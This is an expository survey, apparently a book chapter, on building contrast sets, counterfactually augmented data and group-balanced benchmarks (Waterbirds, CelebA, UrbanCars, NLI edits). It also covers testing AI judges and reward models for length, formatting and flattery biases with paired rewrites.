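Counterfactually augmented data applies the same method to training sets, which need far more items. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired crowd workers to revise film reviews from IMDb and sentence pairs from SNLI. The workers had to make a new label correct, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessary. One worker turned a negative review positive by replacing "worst" with "wildest" and 3 stars with 8. For a premise about students in a lecture hall, a worker changed the hypothesis "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field".

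For reviews, the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2 percent. For sentence pairs, three other workers checked each label, and the researchers discarded about 9 percent of the data. Workers took four to five minutes per revision in the pilot studies and earned $0.65 for each one. The whole project cost $10,778.

Models trained on one version of the reviews did worse on the other:

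| Model | Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (SVM) | 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Linear (SVM) | 1,707 revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| Linear (SVM) | both | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| BERT | 1,707 originals | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT | 1,707 revisions | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| BERT | both | 88.5% | 95.1% |

If the first linear model had used only words that the workers left alone, it would have given both versions of a review the same answer and scored 20 percent on the revisions. It scored 51 percent, which suggests that it used both these words and genuine signs of sentiment. The words with high weights included "romantic" for positive reviews and "horror" for negative ones. Training on both versions removed such associations, because the words that the workers left alone now appeared equally often with both labels.

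On NLI, BERT did much worse on the revisions than on the originals:

| Training pairs | Originals | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |
| 8,300 originals and revisions | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |

Training on three hundred times as much ordinary data raised accuracy on revised premises by only 15 points, to 54.3 percent. Training with a few thousand revised examples raised it more, but accuracy on the original examples was somewhat lower than with an ordinary training set of equal size.

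The revised premises also test for one shortcut, guessing the label from the hypothesis alone. Each hypothesis appears with three premises, one for each label. A model that sees only the hypothesis gives all three pairs the same answer, so it is right on exactly one. It therefore gets one of the two revised pairs right when it gets the original wrong, and neither otherwise. A hypothesis-only model with 69 percent accuracy on originals should score (100 − 69) / 2 = 15.5 percent on revised premises. The one that Kaushik and colleagues trained scored 15.4 percent.

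Experts' edits seem to be harder for models than crowd workers' edits. Gardner and colleagues had experts edit the same film reviews that the crowd workers had edited. BERT models with about 93 to 94 percent accuracy on the originals scored 88.3 percent on the crowd's versions and 84.2 percent on the experts'. The experts may have found less obvious ways to reverse a review's sentiment, although small differences between the models could account for part of this gap.

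### Models learn only what the editors changed

Revisions break up correlations, so models trained on them should also do better on other datasets, and for sentiment they usually did. BERT trained on original and revised film reviews scored 85.1 percent on Amazon product reviews, compared with 80.0 percent for BERT trained on the same number of reviews, all original.

The results for NLI were worse. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on three sets: the 1,700 originals, the same originals plus 6,600 revisions, and 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. On MultiNLI, the model trained with revisions did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than the one trained on ordinary pairs. On test items with "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis, it did worse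 than both.

One likely reason is that revisions repeat most of the original text. The augmented set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size.

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) use a toy model to explain how such edits affect learning. Each input has robust features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and spurious features, whose relation to the label may change in new data. They fit a linear model by least squares. Editing an input changes its robust features to values typical of the other label and leaves its spurious features unchanged. Every spurious feature then appears equally with both labels, so the model gives it no weight.

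But editors rarely change every robust feature. A robust feature they leave unchanged appears equally often with both labels, so the model gives it no weight, as with the spurious features. In the table's example, the robust and spurious features are equally informative in the original data, and the editors change robust features that carry a quarter of the robust signal. Weights are multiples of each feature's average for the positive label. The last column is the mean squared difference from the ideal model on new data where the spurious features no longer predict the label.

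| Training data | Edited robust features | Other robust features | Spurious features | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Edits to all robust features | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Edits to a quarter of the robust signal | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Incomplete edits remove the shortcut here but leave the model worse off than no edits would. The edits help if the editors cover enough of the robust signal.

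Joshi and He looked for this effect in the SNLI revisions. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. Each column below is one training set, each row is one type of test edit, and the figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Test edits | Ordinary SNLI | Word replacements | Insertions | Phrase replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacements | 75.2 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 77.1 |
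| Insertions | 74.9 | 68.6 | 79.3 | 76.4 |
| Phrase replacements | 76.8 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 75.3 |
| Quantifiers ("many" to "three") | 74.4 | 69.9 | 66.3 | 71.3 |
| Negation | 69.3 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions but reduced accuracy on negation by 14 points compared with training on ordinary SNLI. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since results varied by up to 5 points between runs. On BoolQ, training on word replacements improved accuracy on every type of edit tested, including negation, but training on negation slightly reduced accuracy on word and phrase replacements.

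The effect of the revisions also depends on the amount of data and the model. On MultiNLI, the SNLI revisions beat ordinary pairs only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples. They made little difference to BERT (60.2 percent against 59.7), while RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, did better with ordinary pairs (73.8 against 70.0).

Edits can also strengthen a shortcut. Workers often added a negation to create a contradiction, so hypotheses with a negation were contradictions even more often in the revised data than in the original data. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3 to 55.7 percent. High word overlap also became a stronger sign of entailment, although models trained on either kind of data scored below 10 percent on the HANS pairs where that shortcut fails.

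### The same gap in a test set

These experiments were about training, but they also show a weakness in tests. If the editors turn entailments into contradictions by adding "not", a supervisor that answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears will label the edited examples correctly, and the test will fail to expose the shortcut.

Take the premise "The actor danced" and a supervisor that answers "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains "not" and "entailment" otherwise:

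| Hypothesis | Gold label | Supervisor's label |
|---|---|---|
| The actor moved. | entailment | entailment |
| The actor did not move. | contradiction | contradiction |
| The actor sat still. | contradiction | entailment |
| The actor did not sit still. | entailment | contradiction |

An auditor who wrote only the second hypothesis as an edit of the first would record perfect consistency. With all four hypotheses, accuracy is 50 percent and "not" appears once with each label. For "not", this set also follows the guideline from *Competency Problems*, because of the two edits that add it to the first hypothesis, one changes the label and the other keeps it.

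Word overlap causes a similar problem. The easiest way to make a hypothesis false is to put in a new word, such as by changing "The actor paid the judge" to "The actor paid the doctor". The new word breaks the overlap, so a supervisor that follows the overlap rule stops answering "entailment", which is correct. An edit that tests the rule has to keep all the words and swap their roles, as HANS does.

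A simple check is to list the words that the editors inserted, count how often each appears with each new label, and apply the z test. If "not" appears with "contradiction" in 45 of 50 cases, the set needs more edits that pair "not" with other labels. In a similar check on their pairs, Yadav and Bhardwaj found that the rule "a slur means misogyny" scored exactly 50 percent on the sentences that contain a slur, so no supervisor could pass by following it.

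A test set should also include edits that change a suspected shortcut but not the correct label. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, made such edits to short biographies of attorneys and paralegals, changing only the person's gender. They trained six language models on data in which 95 percent of the attorneys and 5 percent of the paralegals were men. On test biographies with the same proportions, the models had an average AUC of 0.99. When the proportions were reversed, the average AUC was 0.27, far below the 0.5 of random guessing. Tests of AI judges use the same kind of edit when they lengthen a response without improving it.

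Even a varied contrast set covers only some of the inputs near each item. Gardner and colleagues therefore say that a low score proves a model wrong near the original items, but a model with a high score may still be wrong there. As with HANS and ANLI, the number of failures doesn't show how many labels in the pool are wrong, because a supervisor that answers "entailment" to both versions of a pair may have labeled the original correctly.

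None of these studies trained a student on labels from a supervisor that had failed its contrast set, so they don't show whether these failures predict errors that the student copies. An auditor still has to compare the student with a control student to find out.

### Edits written by language models

Language models can write edits quickly. Lin (2025), in *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 3,000 edited hypotheses for SNLI in 90 minutes. A small model, ELECTRA-small, scored 89.0 percent on the original test set and 83.2 percent on the edits. Lin reviewed a tenth of the edits by hand and judged them reliable, but gives no error count, so it's hard to know how much of the 5.8-point drop comes from wrong gold labels. The prompt also asked for obvious contradictions, which probably made those edits easier than ones an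 expert would write.

Studies that did count errors found large differences between tasks. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to label edits made by five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each used with two editing methods. The table shows how often people agreed that the label had changed.

| Task | Lowest of ten combinations | Highest of ten combinations |
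|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (2 labels) | 42% | 73% |
| Topic of news articles (4 labels) | 62% | 87% |
| NLI (3 labels) | 100% | 100% |

For sentiment, between a quarter and more than half of the edits failed to reverse the label. The NLI scores were perfect, but the test was lenient. It counted a change to either of the other two labels as a success, so an edit meant to produce a contradiction would pass even if it produced a neutral pair. Each score is also based on only 45 edits, and the annotators' agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

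Stronger models and some filtering give better results. In *UNMASK*, a human reviewer checked 100 edits that were meant to keep the label and that an AI evaluator had already accepted. The reviewer found that 45 of 50 NLI edits and 49 of 50 edits of online comments had kept it. With only 50 NLI edits, the true error rate for NLI could be anywhere from about 3 to 22 percent.

An edited example can have the right label and still contain unintended changes. *iFlip* (2026) reports that earlier editing methods often changed only some mentions of a person or thing, which was too little to change the model's prediction. They also sometimes made unnatural-sounding changes that didn't suit the context. A supervisor might respond to the odd wording rather than to the change the auditor meant to test.

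Matton and colleagues used several checks to prevent this. Claude Opus edited each biography under instructions to change only the gender and leave everything else alone, even awkward phrasing. It could also declare an edit impossible. Claude Sonnet then judged the result from the original text, the edited text and the target gender. If it rejected the edit, Claude Opus had one chance to correct it. Automatic checks then confirmed, among other things, that the gendered words matched the target and that the length was between 0.75 and 1.3 times the original. The researchers discarded any edits that still failed. This could skew the results, because a supervisor may behave differently on texts that are hard to edit.

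A second model can't replace human checks on the labels. Wang and colleagues compared 15 judge models with human annotators, and even the best judge's estimate of the share of labels that had changed was off by 23 percentage points on average. On NLI the judges missed many real changes, while on sentiment they usually counted changes that people didn't see. The judges that came closest to the human labels were from a different model family than the editor and hadn't been fine-tuned on the task. Fine-tuned judges were often further off, even though they were the most accurate on the ordinary test data.

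Wrong gold labels matter most when the supervisor is good. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 edits have the wrong label, and the supervisor errs on 5 percent of the other 900. If it answers the 100 mislabeled edits correctly, the auditor will count 145 failures, of which only 45 are real. Wrong labels lower consistency even more. With three edits per set and independent label errors, a perfect supervisor would score 0.9³, or about 73 percent.

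Checking only the 145 apparent failures would remove the false failures with little work, but it would miss edits where the supervisor and the gold label are wrong in the same way. This is a real risk if similar models wrote the edits and labeled the pool. The auditor should also check a random sample of the edits that the supervisor passed, and the checkers should label each edit without seeing the intended label.

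Checking model-written edits takes up much of the time they save. Wang and colleagues' annotators took about 45 minutes to check 15 edits, or 3 minutes each. An expert usually takes as long to write an edit for a contrast set, although expert edits need checking too.

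## Images grouped by class and misleading attribute

An editor can replace the background of a photograph without changing the object in it. This makes it easier with images than with text to build a test set in which every item's class and value of the misleading attribute are known.

### Birds pasted onto new backgrounds

To make Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues started with bird photographs that came with species names and pixel-level outlines. They counted seabirds (such as gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. Then they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background, either a water scene (ocean or lake) or a land scene (bamboo or broadleaf forest).

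In the training set, 95 percent of each class has the matching background. In the test set, half of each class has it. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the counts:

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

The test set still has 3.5 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so it is balanced only within each class. With the training set's proportions, it would have only about 64 waterbirds on land.

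The training and test sets have different proportions of each group, so average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues weight them by their share of the training set. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, is 99.1, 90.5, 70.1 and 88.3 percent accurate on the four groups, in the order of the table. CLIP's average accuracy is 96.1 percent with the training weights but 91.3 percent with the test weights.

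Some of the gold labels are wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a known error in which three landbird species have the label "waterbird". A supervisor will lose points for classifying these birds correctly.

Training settings also strongly affect accuracy on the worst group. The classifier that scored 60.0 percent on that group had trained for 300 epochs. After one epoch, the same network scored 6.7 percent on it, although its average accuracy was already 93.8 percent. It apparently learned the background before the birds. A weakly trained student and a control student that stop at different points could therefore differ on counterexamples even if neither copied anything.

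Published scores may also be optimistic, because researchers choose training settings using a validation set with the same balanced backgrounds as the test set. A developer with only weak labels wouldn't have such a set.

### Groups that already exist in the data

Nobody edited the celebrity faces in CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues formed the groups from existing annotations of hair color and gender.

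| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| Man, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| Woman, blond | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| Man, blond | 1,387 | 180 |

The shortcut works mainly for men. In the training set, 98 percent of men are not blond, so a model that answers "not blond" for every man is rarely wrong. Only 24 percent of women are blond, so being a woman is poor evidence of blond hair. Blond men are therefore the main counterexamples, whereas in Waterbirds the background is misleading for both classes.

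Groups of natural images avoid the odd look of pasted images, but they may differ in more than the chosen attribute. For example, blond men in CelebA may have darker hair than blond women, which would make their hair color harder to classify even for a model that ignores gender.

Rare groups are also hard to enlarge. Sagawa and colleagues grouped MultiNLI examples by label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation. They combined the training and development data and made a new split with 30 percent for testing, which gave them more test examples of rare combinations, such as entailments with a negation. An auditor who builds groups from a label pool can do the same, but this leaves less data for training.

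BFFHQ, another common face set, consists of portraits from Flickr. The task is to classify people as young or old, and gender is the misleading attribute. Nearly all the young people in the training images are women, and nearly all the old people are men.

### Separating the background from the effect of editing

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduces several versions of the ImageNet-9 test images, which fall into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The Mixed-Same version puts each object on a background from another image of its own class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a randomly chosen class. The drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand measures how much a model relies on the background's class.

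The table shows why Mixed-Same is necessary. Both rows are for the same type of network, ResNet-50.

| Training data | Original images | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Drop from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| Only the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

The second network seems to depend more on backgrounds, even though both networks lose about 20 points from the original images to Mixed-Rand. The first loses most of those points on Mixed-Same, where the background still fits the class, so most of its added errors seem to come from the editing, while most of the second network's seem to come from misleading backgrounds.

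Testing with random backgrounds can understate how much a classifier relies on the background. Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5 percent of the objects they tested had at least one background that made a classifier predict the background's class.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) matches Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images that show the same object in the same position. Each pair works like a contrast pair in which the edit changes the shortcut but not the correct label. In Waterbirds, each bird appears on only one background, so the groups contain different birds. An auditor who has the birds' outlines could paste each bird onto both backgrounds.

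### Two misleading attributes at once

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, describe the UrbanCars task as telling urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. Each image has two shortcuts, an urban or rural background and an object typical of one setting, such as a traffic light or a cow. The two classes, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups.

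If an auditor grouped the images only by car and background, a pickup in a city next to a traffic light would be in the same group as a pickup in a city next to a cow. A model might classify the second image correctly because of the cow, which would hide part of its failure on the first.

Each additional binary attribute doubles the number of groups. With two classes, five binary attributes produce 64 groups, many of which may contain only a few images.

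### Accuracy on a small group

If a model's true accuracy on a group is p and the group has n test images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

In one of Sagawa and colleagues' comparisons, a standard classifier scored 47.8 percent on CelebA's worst group, blond men. That group has 180 images, so the standard error is 3.7 points and the true figure could easily be anywhere from 40 to 55 percent. A score of 63.7 percent on the 642 images of waterbirds on land has a standard error of 1.9 points.

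The same comparison included two methods for improving accuracy on rare groups, which scored 83.3 and 88.9 percent on CelebA's worst group. In a group of 180 photographs, that is a difference of ten. Whether it could be chance depends on how many photographs only one of the two models got right. The difference is probably real if the better model alone was right on ten photographs and the other model alone was right on none, but it could easily be chance if those counts were 30 and 20.

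Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low when the groups are small, because the lowest score is partly due to chance. If a supervisor is 80 percent accurate on each of four groups, with 100 test images per group, its lowest measured accuracy will average about 76 percent. With eight such groups, it will average about 74 percent. An auditor could mistake this gap for evidence of a shortcut. To avoid that, the auditor can decide in advance which group the suspected shortcut should harm, or use half of the images to find the worst group and the other half to measure accuracy on it.

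Measuring a group's accuracy to within 5 points takes about 385 images if the accuracy is near 50 percent, and about 140 if it is near 90 percent. These counts account only for uncertainty from the choice of test images. Differences between training runs add uncertainty when the auditor compares students.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Most research with these sets compares training methods meant to stop models from using shortcuts. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the sets often rank these methods differently, which suggests that they don't all measure the same ability.

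In published results from SubpopBench, a comparison of 22 methods, the best method on Waterbirds was DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on data with equal groups. DFR was second worst on NICO++, a set of everyday objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass or dim light. Across methods, worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated, and even those on Waterbirds and CelebA had only a mild positive correlation. The methods' scores varied by similar amounts on Waterbirds and NICO++, so the disagreement did not arise because one set had become too easy.

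Bell and colleagues then proposed three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM failure:** a model with ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM, which minimizes average error) should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
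- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem.

### The K statistic

The third criterion requires a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues use K, which estimates how much a shortcut adds to the difficulty of a task. They train two copies of the same model. One has ordinary training, while the other gives each training image a weight equal to the total number of images divided by the number in its group. In Waterbirds, a landbird on land has a weight of about 1.4 and a waterbird on land about 86, so the second model pays a high price for relying on the background. Then

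K = log [P(correct labels | images, reweighted model) / P(correct labels | images, ordinary model)]

where the images and labels come from the worst test group. If the reweighted model gives the correct label of an image a probability of 0.8 and the ordinary model gives it 0.2, the ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.4. A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot, and a K near zero means that it makes little difference.

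The published values are probably averages per image, since a sum over hundreds of images would usually be much larger. If so, the reweighted model typically assigns the correct label about 3.7 times as much probability as the ordinary model does on Waterbirds, and about 11 times as much on CelebA.

K depends on how strongly the attribute correlates with the label and how easily the model can learn the attribute and the real task. Bell and colleagues tested this on altered versions of Waterbirds. K rose when they strengthened the link between bird and background or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds, which made the shortcut harder to use. Errors in the background annotations made K less reliable.

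They measured convergent validity by calculating how closely each pair of benchmarks agreed on the methods' scores, and how quickly that agreement fell as the difference in K grew. A value of 0.41 means that the correlation fell by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups (points) | Spread across methods (points) | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
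| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues made two of these sets as checks. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and its K matches Waterbirds' K. In Animals vs. Plants, the attribute is the continent where a photograph was taken. The continent is hard to see in the image, so K for this set should be low.

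NICO++ has a K of −0.47, which suggests that its difficulty comes mostly from something other than the shortcut. A method that does well on Waterbirds by reducing reliance on backgrounds would then have little to fix on NICO++.

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG meets none of the criteria and that MultiNLI fails on convergent validity. ImageNetBG is the original version of ImageNet-9 without background annotations, so its groups are just the nine classes, and the result is not evidence against comparing Mixed-Same with Mixed-Rand. The MultiNLI groups are based on negation, so that result doesn't apply to HANS. Bell and colleagues also say that K values from text and image models aren't comparable, which makes it hard to interpret how MultiNLI's agreement with image sets changes with K.

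The high validity of Waterbirds may be partly due to Citybirds. The two sets use the same birds and have the same K, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence.

As a practical test, Bell and colleagues chose for each dataset the method that did best on the benchmark with the nearest K. Compared with choosing by average score, this gave the best or joint best result on five of eight datasets, though the gains were mostly small. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.8 to 86.7 percent on Waterbirds but fell from 75.9 to 72.3 percent on MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors.

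### Applying the criteria to labelers

Bell and colleagues ranked training methods, not labelers, so their results don't show which set best exposes a weak supervisor's errors. The criteria are still useful for checking a diagnostic set:

- A model that certainly uses the shortcut should fail on the counterexamples. An auditor can create one by training a small classifier on data where the attribute nearly always matches the class. If it does equally well on all groups, the set can't detect the shortcut.
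- If every candidate supervisor gets about the same score, the set can't help choose between them.
- A second set for the same shortcut, with different images, should rank the supervisors in a similar order.

K is harder to transfer because it compares two models trained on the grouped data, and a prompted model that labels images directly has no such pair. But an auditor could calculate a similar ratio for the control student and the weakly trained student on counterexamples. The ratio might show that weak labels had made the student less confident in the right answer even where its answer hadn't changed.

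### Supervisors that never saw the skewed training images

Waterbirds tests whether a model learns to rely on the background from skewed training images, so it suits a supervisor fine-tuned on those images. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two versions of CLIP on them in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*. Worst-group accuracy was 23 and 32 points lower with ordinary fine-tuning than with a method that discourages use of the background, although average accuracy was the same.

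A pretrained model that labels the test images directly may never have learned that shortcut. Yang and colleagues found that CLIP had not learned CelebA's link between gender and hair color. A pretrained model can also fail for unrelated reasons, such as wrong gold labels or a definition of blond that differs from the dataset's.

For example, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, whether the people in CelebA had blond hair. Their paper, *SpurLens*, is mainly about finding unlisted shortcuts.

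| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| Not blond | 81.7% | 74.8% |

Qwen2-VL did well on blond men, the group on which classifiers trained on CelebA usually fail. Its worst group, at 74.8 percent accuracy, was women who were not blond, because it labeled too many of them blond. Gender may still play a part, since the model made this mistake more often with women than with men, but ambiguous hair colors could also explain the difference. Hosseini and colleagues found that many of the disputed labels were unclear even to people. Someone who saw only the worst-group accuracy might wrongly conclude that the model had a milder form of the classifiers' problem.

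On Waterbirds, the background had a larger effect. Hosseini and colleagues listed the waterbird species in the prompt, so the models didn't have to infer the definition.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |

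Hosseini and colleagues warn that the models may be reacting to the fact that the images are artificial rather than to the background. But every image in the set is artificial, so pasting alone can't easily explain differences of 13 to 46 points between backgrounds. It could explain some of the differences if a gull in a bamboo forest is more unusual for the model than a gull at sea.

The models also tend toward a default answer regardless of background. LLaVA often outputs "no" for waterbirds even on water, and Llama outputs "yes" for 29 percent of landbirds on land. Comparing results for the same class on both backgrounds is therefore more informative than the worst-group score alone.

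Newer work still uses these sets to evaluate pretrained models. For example, *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) tests a correction method on Waterbirds and CelebA. The broadest evidence comes from Sarridis and colleagues, who tested 194 models that label an image by finding the most similar text description. The table shows four of these models, with overall accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on the other sets.

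| Model | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP SO400M | 83.1% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | 85.0% | 85.8% | 73.6% |
| MetaCLIP 2 H | 82.3% | 84.4% | 76.8% |
| MetaCLIP 2 bigG | 83.0% | 86.0% | 31.2% |

The four are within 3 points of one another on ImageNet and 5 points on CelebA, but 55 points apart on UrbanCars. Across all 194 models, ImageNet accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.68 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA but only 0.27 on UrbanCars. A supervisor that does well on one shortcut may therefore fail when two occur together.

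Choosing a larger model isn't a reliable remedy. In comparisons where only model size changed, larger models gained an average of 2.6 points on ImageNet but lost 4.2 on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with scores rising in 12 comparisons and falling in 13. None of the models had more than 3.6 billion parameters, so these results don't show how today's largest models would do.

Natural photographs in unusual settings avoid the problem of pasted images. *SwordBench* (2026) uses one such set, CounterAnimal, which shows 45 kinds of animals in common surroundings and in uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass. The images also differ in ways other than their surroundings. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) cautions that a model's accuracy doesn't prove whether it relied on the animal or the background, even when accuracy is lower in uncommon surroundings.

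For a pretrained supervisor, an auditor will usually learn more from images in the label pool than from Waterbirds. A supervisor that labels products in shop photographs, for example, may be relying on the shelf behind them. To test this, the auditor can cut out a few hundred products and paste each one onto two new shelves, one where it belongs and one where it doesn't. If the supervisor labels the product correctly only on the matching shelf, the shelf is influencing its answer. If it fails on both, the editing may be the cause. Unedited photographs of misplaced products would then show whether the same errors occur in the pool.

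## Paired responses for testing AI judges and reward models

Many weak labels are preferences. They record which of two answers to a prompt is better, and they come from an AI judge or a reward model (a model trained to give each answer a score). A reward model's scores usually become a preference through the formula

P(answer 1 is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

AI labels may not match human preferences, so *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines a large set of them with a smaller set of human labels. A student model can learn from labeled pairs or through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

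The shortcuts here are attributes such as length, formatting and flattery. A counterexample is a pair in which the worse answer has more of the attribute. As with contrast sets, an auditor can make these pairs by editing existing answers.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

Comparing a reward model's average score for long and short answers doesn't isolate the effect of length, because long answers may also be more accurate. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of an attribute as a difference between two versions of the same answer:

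effect = average of (score with the attribute − score without it)

A language model can rewrite a response to change one attribute, but it tends to change other things too. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos almost every time, whatever else it is supposed to change. RATE therefore rewrites the response twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and compares the two rewrites. Because both rewrites contain these unintended changes, the effects of the changes cancel out.

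Reber and colleagues tested this by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter itself should have almost no effect on the score. One review gave these results:

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with typos ("It wsa great to see smoe of…") | yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite ("Great to see some of…") | no | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite ("It was great to see some of…") | yes | −5.6 |

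Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The proof that this works assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes are the same in both directions, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the attribute's effect. The first assumption may fail for length, because a model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one, so an auditor should read a sample of the pairs.

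On several leading reward models, the double-rewrite estimate of the effect of length was much smaller than the estimate from directly comparing long and short answers. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be largely an artifact of the measurement. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

### Five biases in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewrites to test for five biases: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each bias, GPT-4o answered 100 queries, rewrote its answers to add the attribute, then rewrote the results to remove it. The queries for length, lists and jargon came from real users. The flattery queries expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the vagueness queries were mostly research questions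 about language processing.

Unlike pairs that hold the content fixed, the vagueness pairs vary it. The prompts call for one response that touches on many aspects of the topic and another that treats a single aspect in depth. Neither is better by construction, so human preference has to be the standard. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the biases, and the researchers judged the vagueness pairs.

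The study tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset. The table shows how often the models and the human majority preferred the answer with the added attribute.

| Added attribute | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | about the same |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Flattery | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

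Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) favored flattery much more strongly, choosing the flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

The reward models chose flattery about as often as people did but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6 percent of the flattery pairs. Some of that disagreement is noise in the human labels. The reported agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so the score of 71.9 percent for length means that all three people agreed on only about 16 percent of the length pairs. All three agreed on about 22 percent of the flattery pairs and 57 percent of the vagueness pairs. Three coin tosses would agree 25 percent of the time, although people could also answer "tie", which makes unanimity rarer. For length and flattery, the overall preference rates are therefore better evidence than disagreement on individual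 pairs.

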